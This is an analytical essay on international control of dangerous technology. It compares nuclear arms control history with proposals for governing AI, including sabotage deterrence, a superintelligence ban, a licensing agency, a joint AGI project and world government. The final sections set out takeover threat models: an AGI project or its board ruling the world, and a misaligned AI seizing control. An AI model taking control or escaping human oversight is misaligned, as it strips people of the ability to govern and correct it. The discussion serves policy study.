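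The two sides moved closer that autumn. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose verification altogether. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By late December Gromyko had also accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the veto over punishments was the only major point still in dispute. On 30 December the Commission adopted the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it got no further.

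The veto was an odd point to fail on, because it hardly mattered. Wallace noted that if any country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they thought necessary, including by war. Time's *Atomic Age* similarly argued that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished for it. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

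The United States kept building bombs throughout the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons between them.

### Why it failed

Some historians and analysts put much of the blame on the American offer. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, reports their lesson for AI, which is that a proposal that locks in one country's lead won't look fair to its rivals. Skobel'tsyn saw the plan this way in 1946. He expected any international authority to be, in reality, "probably… American".

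A fairer plan might have failed anyway, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He opposed foreign inspectors, and he doesn't appear to have feared an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The Wilson Center account likewise treats the Soviet concessions of late 1946 as a way to deny the United States a propaganda victory, rather than as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin's refusal may have been partly a response to the American position.

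Many Americans also saw no urgent need for a deal because they expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Like the confident Blue in the earlier example, he expected to win, but he overestimated how long the American lead would last.

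Inspection was the hardest problem to fix. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) identify it as the main reason why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. Inspectors able to find a secret Soviet bomb programme would also have found the targets for an American attack on it, and one obstacle to such an attack was that American planners didn't know where to aim. Several American generals favoured preventive war, and a listener recalled the philosopher and pacifist Bertrand Russell making the case for one in a speech. Stalin therefore had a sound military reason to keep inspectors out, whatever else he wanted.

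Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would not have been enough, and that success would have needed something like equal military strength on both sides, far greater fear of an arms race, or a different Soviet leader. The evidence supports them, although they acknowledge that historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. This was one episode in an unusually hostile period, so it does not show that control of a powerful technology always fails. But it does count against the idea that a well-designed plan is enough.

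### Four agreements that governments accepted

Since 1946, governments have agreed to several treaties that limit dangerous technologies. Four of them differ in ways that help explain when major powers accept limits.

| Agreement | What members gave up | Could others detect cheating? | What outsiders lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Most members: the right to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers: very little | At declared sites, usually; at secret sites, poorly | Little at first; later, most nuclear imports |
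| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No; it has no inspectors | Almost nothing |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, on a timetable | Yes, largely from air samples | Trade in those chemicals |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Usually, at declared sites | Trade in many industrial chemicals |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Oppenheimer's group had rejected a similar system, and Iraq's case supported their view. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors, yet it ran a secret weapons programme that became fully known only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested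 a bomb three years later.

Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared that 15 or more might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is only part of the reason. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that at first it lacked effective verification, and that France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out. American promises to defend allies, and threats to abandon them, also persuaded some governments not to build a bomb. The treaty's main burden fell on countries other than the superpowers, and according to Boudreaux and colleagues, it became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

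The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government can break a treaty on a large scale when nobody inspects. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, after officials concluded that they added little to its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, secretly expanded its own programme soon after signing, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The truth emerged only after defectors described the programme and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior managers, later said he had believed that the Americans were hiding one too. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft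 inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose American secrets, which is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe.

Inspectors have had more success with chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, they verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared stocks, most of them Russian and American. Members can demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, although none did in the treaty's first 25 years. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack, and investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The treaty also restricts trade with outsiders, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly to avoid losing exports. But countries with nuclear weapons no longer had much use for chemical ones.

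The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success, and it was also the easiest to agree on. It mainly covers CFCs, which were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, but no country depended on them for its security. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same, so the United States faced the opposite of a prisoner's dilemma. Rich countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones switch, and China and India then joined. Cheating can be detected by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

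In these cases, the major powers gave up only technologies that were of little use to them or easy to replace. They kept the ones they expected to decide the balance of power, such as nuclear weapons, and limited everyone else's access to them.

The best evidence that major powers can agree to forgo a potentially decisive technology is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. An effective defence could have given either side a decisive advantage. The two countries accepted the limit when their arsenals were roughly equal, neither was confident that a defence would work, and satellites could spot large radars and launch sites without inspectors on the ground. These conditions all favoured an agreement. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker and one of them no longer held.

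### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways AI differs from nuclear technology, most of which make AI harder to control. Private companies lead its development, much of the science is public, and AI already has great economic value in many industries. Its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. Governments can detect a nuclear test from abroad, but they have no comparable way to detect the training of a dangerous AI model.

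The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI for diplomacy may be what happens to the side that falls behind. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, further weapons add little to its security. This plateau helped make the treaties of the 1960s and 1970s possible, because neither superpower had much to fear from halting its buildup. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau for AI. Without one, the major powers may never reach the kind of stalemate in which they found nuclear limits acceptable.

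Some of the differences favour international control of AI. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. The United States and China now trade heavily, and each can read much of the other's published research. Before Hiroshima, the American and British governments kept the bomb secret from nearly everyone, whereas the public can debate advanced AI before it arrives.

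RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* disputes another common objection, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI doesn't. It argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were themselves disputes about where the line lay, and that governments settled it through long negotiation. The 1946 consultants also started from the overlap between nuclear power and bombs. Hatz adds that a precedent can be useful because of its differences, for instance by showing that a measure that worked for uranium would fail for software. The planners based part of their scheme on denaturing, a technical safeguard that nobody had shown would work, and a treaty on AI could easily repeat the mistake.

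### AI diplomacy up to December 2026

Talks on AI have produced many declarations but few obligations. The UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024 adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue. Simon Chesterman, a lawyer who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, thinks the summit fell well short of what advocates of a strong agency wanted. He writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The advisory body had found that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that at least a hundred belonged to none.

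In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes most of these commitments on AI as "soft law", meaning they aren't legally binding. Natorski also finds that governments still make the main decisions, even where companies and campaigners take part. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but it doesn't cover national defence and lets governments exempt their national security work.

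American policy then turned against international control. According to NIPP, an American security think tank, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The same week Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, so he was evidently willing to support international verification of a ban on weapons that the United States had given up long ago.

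China took the opposite public position. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Membership would give China influence over the rules, but the proposal didn't commit China to any limit on its own models.

The UN created the two bodies it had promised. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025 and approved its members the following February over American opposition. The panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lets governments discuss the panel's findings but has no power to make rules. Leaders again called for international action on AI at the UN in September 2026, but their speeches placed no obligations on governments.

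The United States and China have taken the most significant recent steps. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. Axios reported in September 2026 that, after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't commit either country to building less powerful AI, so it is closer to a hotline than to an arms control treaty.

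Accounts of the meeting in Shenzhen that November differ. Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails" he had in mind. According to the Chinese account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. If Bessent was right, the promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, but either side could deny or reinterpret it much more easily.

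UN talks on military AI have also moved slowly. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported that they had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

By the standards of the four treaties, none of this yet amounts to control. Neither the United States nor China has accepted an international limit on how powerful an AI system it may build, so inspectors have nothing to check. A country would also lose little by staying out.

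### Whether reform needs a crisis

Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He points to the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. He also traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo against chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. If he is right, advocates of a strong world body for AI can do little until there is a crisis.

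Some crises have led to quick agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Moscow–Washington hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Both were modest measures aimed at the failure that had just happened.

Chesterman's other examples are weaker. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima and grew out of an American proposal to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy. The ban on possessing chemical weapons came 75 years after the First World War and shortly after the end of the Cold War. If a crisis can take decades to have its effect, almost any institution will have one in its past, which makes the claim very hard to disprove.

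Some agreements were reached without a disaster. No biological attack preceded the Biological Weapons Convention. Chesterman himself cites the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 was alarming, but governments signed the protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole. More recently, Vaynman has looked for the causes of arms control in domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

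Chesterman could fairly reply that these treaties were too narrow to count as major change in the global order. Excluding them leaves mainly the League of Nations and the United Nations, both of which followed world wars. Two cases can't establish that a crisis is necessary, but they suggest that governments rarely create general-purpose world institutions in calm times.

A crisis is not enough to bring about international control. As Chesterman's argument would predict, Hiroshima made radical proposals respectable and turned some of them into official policy, but it also led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb programme and Britain to restart its own. An AI disaster could have both effects too, particularly if it showed how powerful the technology was. A government that saw a rival's system cripple a power grid might want a treaty, or it might want a similar system of its own. If the crisis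 were a loss of control over a superintelligence, or one country gaining a decisive advantage, it could come too late for any agreement.

Smaller shocks may be more useful. Chesterman observes that in mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity were beginning to change official attitudes after the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview. The dialogue and incident channel followed within months, though the timing alone doesn't show that these worries led to them.

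The chance to agree on international control may also be brief. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by the middle of 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American administration had given up on international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. Oppenheimer's group had worked fast, but Baruch didn't present his version of their plan until June, when the opportunity had largely passed.

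## Choosing how much authority to transfer

Governments that want to stop a technology race must decide how much authority to transfer to a global institution. The less they transfer, the easier it is for one of them to start racing again, but an institution strong enough to prevent that could also abuse its power.

| Option | What it could stop | What it would struggle to stop | What it costs governments |
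|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival's large, visible project | A hidden or well-defended project | Nothing on paper; in practice, security from foreign attack |
| Ban treaty | Large-scale training, and research that makes it cheaper | A major power that openly leaves | More capable AI, perhaps for decades |
| Inspection and licensing agency | Careless or unlicensed training by members | A race with a power outside the agency | The final decision on what their companies may train |
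| Joint project | A race among its members | A race with an outsider that rejects its terms | Their own frontier programmes |
| World government | In principle, any dangerous project anywhere | Its own abuses | Independence on common matters |

### Deterrence without an institution

Governments could try to restrain one another without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China can already do this, because each could sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments have a reason to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, because the rival could either lose control of the superintelligence and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else.

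Rival governments would start by spying. If that revealed a threat, an insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could make the chips fail more often, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The governments would then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and after that to missiles. A government could bury its data centre, but spies could still get in, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

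The threat of sabotage deters racing only if a government loses enough when its attempt fails. In the Blue and Green example, mutual restraint is worth 57 points to each side and racing alone is worth 72. If sabotage merely stopped a project and returned both sides to restraint, a government would lose nothing by trying. If the other side catches half of all attempts, a failed attempt must leave the racer more than 15 points worse off than restraint to deter it. If the other side catches nine in ten, a loss of 2 points is enough. Deterrence therefore needs either excellent spying or very damaging sabotage, and very damaging sabotage is more likely to start a war.

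*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM can work without lengthy treaty negotiations, but they also want governments to maintain it deliberately. They recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centres, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They also want each side to make clear what it would attack and when, and to accept inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer chatbot. Governments that did all this would already have much of an arms control agreement.

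### A treaty that bans superintelligence

A treaty banning superintelligence would restrain countries by a rule instead of the threat of sabotage. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence at home and agree to prevent it everywhere else. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that such a treaty is enforceable because so few companies can make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller chips to make monitoring much harder, perhaps within a few years.

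Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, have drafted a full agreement. Under it, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and training with more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Developers could add no more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model. These limits are strict enough to prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, though people could go on using R1 itself.

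The draft also requires owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, to move them into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cheat who stayed within the limit would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, even with the chips running at full speed.

Limiting computation would not be enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could take a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today and train its equivalent within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, though Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

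The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. They would give up a lot of freedom to act but very little control over the rules. The other members would accept limits that those two governments could change without their consent. Any member could withdraw after giving a year's notice. During that year, it would have to cooperate with steps to keep it from building superintelligence after it left.

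Scher and colleagues acknowledge that members would forgo useful AI under the ban they propose, possibly for decades. The United States would also give up its technological lead, and investors would lose money. But they argue that a smaller ban would achieve little. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

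Proposals for a ban differ on how long it should last. MIRI's would last until researchers had a record of solving the relevant safety problems and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse. *Local detours on a narrow path* discusses a plan for a 20-year moratorium. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes an American bill that would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill too. Each national law would bind only one country's companies, but it could show other governments that an offer to negotiate was sincere.

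Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that a treaty nobody can verify would be ineffective. Verification is central to MIRI's draft, so the second objection mostly doesn't apply to it, but the first is harder to answer. Miotti replies that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to build something that could overpower its security forces. If every government believed that, a race would be easy to stop, but many advocates of racing believe their own side could keep control.

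The danger of superintelligence is also not enough by itself to justify a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for the danger much more fully than it argues that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt one now. On timing, Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which is far more intrusive. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also means that the 2025 draft may become too weak while governments negotiate.

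Governments could approach a ban in stages. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 resembles an early step in this plan.

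### An agency that inspects and licenses

A licensing agency would allow powerful AI but decide who could build it and under what conditions. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international chemical weapons inspectorate, see a precedent for governing AI in the control of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases (*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield explains how such an agency might fit with other institutions, and describes four that would reinforce one another (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024).

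| Institution | Model | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Permits for rocket launches | Require notice, and later permission, for the largest training runs | Stops at the border |
| International AI Agency | International Atomic Energy Agency | Set safety standards, inspect projects and share benefits | Cannot compel countries that stay out |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Deny advanced chips to countries that fail the agency's standards | Encourages smuggling and rival chip industries |
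| Allied partnership with companies | F-35 fighter programme | Carry out the largest training runs jointly | Excludes China |

The scheme is enforced by controlling access to AI chips. A company that refused domestic regulation could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier model, and a country that refused inspection could not import them. Stockpiling would not help for long, because new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield points out that chips are easier to control than the equipment for making nuclear material in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips depend on between one and three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

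Belfield defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say that AI is software, which nobody can lock in a vault. He accepts this about finished models but argues that producing one requires huge data centres and a great deal of electricity. He assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and concedes that his case would be much weaker if it didn't. The threefold annual gain in efficiency that worries Scher and colleagues is therefore also a problem for his proposal. His agency would have no power to stop the research behind those gains, so its compute threshold would cover less and less unless the agency kept lowering it.

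How much authority such an agency takes depends on what it inspects. Belfield's agency would check individual companies and data centres. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter version in 2023, in which an international body would certify each country's regulators, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits aviation authorities. Governments would still make the decisions about each model, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a regulator was being lenient.

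Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. Such an allied agency could stop member countries' companies from undercutting one another on safety, and stop a small country from becoming a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven. But it would do little about the race between the United States and China. China also objects to export controls, the incentive the scheme relies on. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written largely by Chinese institutions, says these controls make cooperation harder and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. Belfield answers that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls don't.

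American politics has also shifted away from Belfield's proposal. In September 2024, he counted President Biden's executive order on AI among the first steps towards his proposed agency. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### A joint project: Intelsat for AGI

Governments could merge the many separate programmes instead of policing them. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a detailed plan for this, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite consortium. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

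The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because MacAskill hopes that China will join. Taiwan, China, other countries and very large companies could buy a stake later, but the companies would have no vote. The United States would hold a narrow majority of votes and decide most matters alone, but not the most important ones. MacAskill says he isn't happy that this leaves out most of the world's people, but he defends it as perhaps the only arrangement the United States would accept.

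Members would give the project a monopoly on frontier training. Anyone in a member country who wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations would need the project's approval, and would have to show that the model was not acquiring the ability to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because MacAskill wants one developer to reach superintelligence with a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, or to pause for a few months.

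The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Governments could help by ordering chips years ahead and speeding up power plant construction. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The project would use kill switches and divided control of the models to stop any one member from seizing it. The treaty would be provisional.

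MacAskill accepts that his plan would bring AGI sooner, and he would gladly make that trade for more control over its development. Scher and colleagues would not, because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that an international body would know no more about how to do it than a company would.

Countries outside the project could still benefit if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack members. They would get cheap access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. The benefits are meant to make countries less inclined to steal the technology or race against the project.

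The plan may not offer China enough. It reserves 10 per cent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. China would receive about 1 per cent of the total equity without paying. It could buy more, but a government that thinks it has even a modest chance of winning a race would presumably want much better terms. China would also have to believe the promise about sovereignty, which the commitment problem makes difficult.

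MacAskill's proposal gives the United States several reasons to join, even though it could build AGI alone. Other countries would share the costs, which might reach $1 trillion for a single training run by the end of the decade. They would supply talented researchers, some of whom might refuse to help a purely American project, and they could guarantee the United States first claim on the best chips. The United States would also keep most of the control.

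Other democracies could also apply pressure. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. MacAskill admits many of these threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed an intelligence explosion was close. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan requires so little of the United States. Belfield is more doubtful about the allies' leverage, since Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for defense.

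Belfield's own version of a joint project would require Washington to give up even less authority. Allies would contribute money and resources, as they did to the F-35 fighter, but the American government would consult them instead of giving them votes. He judges this partnership better for safety, legitimacy and peace than a private project or a purely national one, but less feasible than either. One of his reasons for favoring it is that several governments would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret, so a rival would have less to fear. That reassurance is weaker if the allies have no vote, because they could leave the project or leak its plans but could not stop the United States from acting.

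### The case that only a world government is enough

All these arrangements leave some government free to stay out or withdraw. People who think a world government is necessary regard that freedom as the source of the danger. After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein urged the United States to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government that it would found with Britain and the Soviet Union. Emery Reves, whose *The Anatomy of Peace* was a bestseller in 1945, argued that wars between groups end only when a higher law governs all of them, as happened when kings subdued feudal lords. The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls such writers "nuclear one worlders". They thought that states could no longer protect their people, and that this protection was the main reason to have states.

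Many of them expected either world government or nuclear war fairly soon, and neither has happened. This counts against their timing more than their underlying claim. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been about 46 per cent. The absence of nuclear war so far therefore doesn't rule out a risk of that size, which would be intolerable over several centuries.

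Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current. In another, powerful states can safely destroy their rivals by striking first, so each has a reason to attack before the others do.

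Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no global authority can reliably resolve conflicts between states, and people's motives vary widely. Much stronger policing could deal with the homemade bomb, and effective global governance could deal with the first strike and with a dangerous race. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and he doesn't claim that the benefits of these powers would outweigh the danger of tyranny. His argument requires an authority that no major power can defy when the stakes are highest, though this doesn't strictly have to be a world government.

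Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that people and states fight partly because they want others to recognise them as equals. As weapons become more destructive, even weak groups can hurt those who deny them recognition. Wendt concludes that only a shared monopoly on legitimate force can end the struggle, and he guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years. But his mechanism works only if the weak can hurt the strong. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could deny recognition to everyone else with little risk to itself.

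One reply to these arguments is that narrow regimes are enough. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer without a world parliament, and nuclear inspectors do not need the power to tax. This reply is persuasive when dangerous technologies arrive one at a time, with years of warning, but less so if an intelligence explosion produces many in quick succession, because each would need its own negotiation. The necessity argument therefore depends heavily on how fast technology advances.

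Another reply is that several overlapping institutions would adapt better than one. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, finds that a central body can have more political power and spare countries from attending dozens of forums. It can also be slow and brittle, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract members. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body could be better than scattered ones, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. This risk is greater for a world government because, unlike a failed agency, it might be able to prevent its own replacement. However, overlapping institutions would also let a government choose the forum with the weakest rules, which is a serious fault in a race.

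In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that the whole project was mistaken because nobody can create a government simply by deciding to, and governments have only a limited ability to unite a community. Laws work mainly because most people already accept them. The American founders, whom world federalists liked to cite, were strengthening a union that had already fought a war together. Niebuhr thought the forces pulling the world together, such as trade and the fear of nuclear war, were too weak. He observed that peoples had often united against a common enemy, but never because they feared one another.

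Italy, however, had a national government before most of its inhabitants spoke Italian, and common schools, courts and armies helped to turn many populations into nations. Niebuhr accepted that governments could help a little, so the dispute is about how much. Fear of a Chinese or American superintelligence would divide the world in the way he described, but fear of a superintelligence that nobody controlled might unite it against a common enemy. Even so, he gives a good reason to doubt that governments could establish a world state by consent in the few years that many AI researchers think are left.

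### How an AGI project could become a world government

Niebuhr's one exception was tyranny, which can sometimes impose a government where no community exists. The first AGI project could do the same in the scenario mentioned earlier, from MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's note for Forethought. They expect the project's board to have the final say whenever the AI's rules are unclear.

For the board to end up ruling the world, four things need to be true:

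- **Alignment:** the project can make its AI do what the board wants. If it can't, the AI may take control instead.
- **Speed:** the intelligence explosion moves fast enough, and lasts long enough, to put the project far ahead.
- **Concentration:** the project can keep advancing without chips, electricity or expertise that outsiders could withhold.
- **No effective check:** nobody else stops the project, or forces it to share its models, in time.

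The chance of all four would be about 6 per cent if each had an even chance and they were independent, but they aren't independent. A fast explosion would make the scenario more likely by leaving others less time to intervene. It would also leave the project less time to make its AI obey, which makes a loss of control more likely and this scenario less likely.

The outside checks on a project depend on who runs it. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could watch it and take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared its models. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, since it would have more military power, fewer possible opponents and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. The multilateral project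 that MacAskill favours would therefore be the hardest for outsiders to restrain, and its safety would depend mostly on its members restraining one another.

MacAskill and Hadshar hold their recommendations weakly and offer them only as what follows from taking this scenario seriously. They prefer a government-led project to a private one, because companies have no experience of governing and a chief executive could become a dictator. They also expect that a government would seize a private project anyway, hastily and without allies. They prefer several governments to one, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can resist. They would make the arrangement temporary, because people could design a better one later with AI's help.

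Their most contestable recommendation is that a coalition of democracies, rather than all countries, should govern the project. They doubt that the United States would accept a global vote. They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. Finally, they argue that moving from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the vote from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold.

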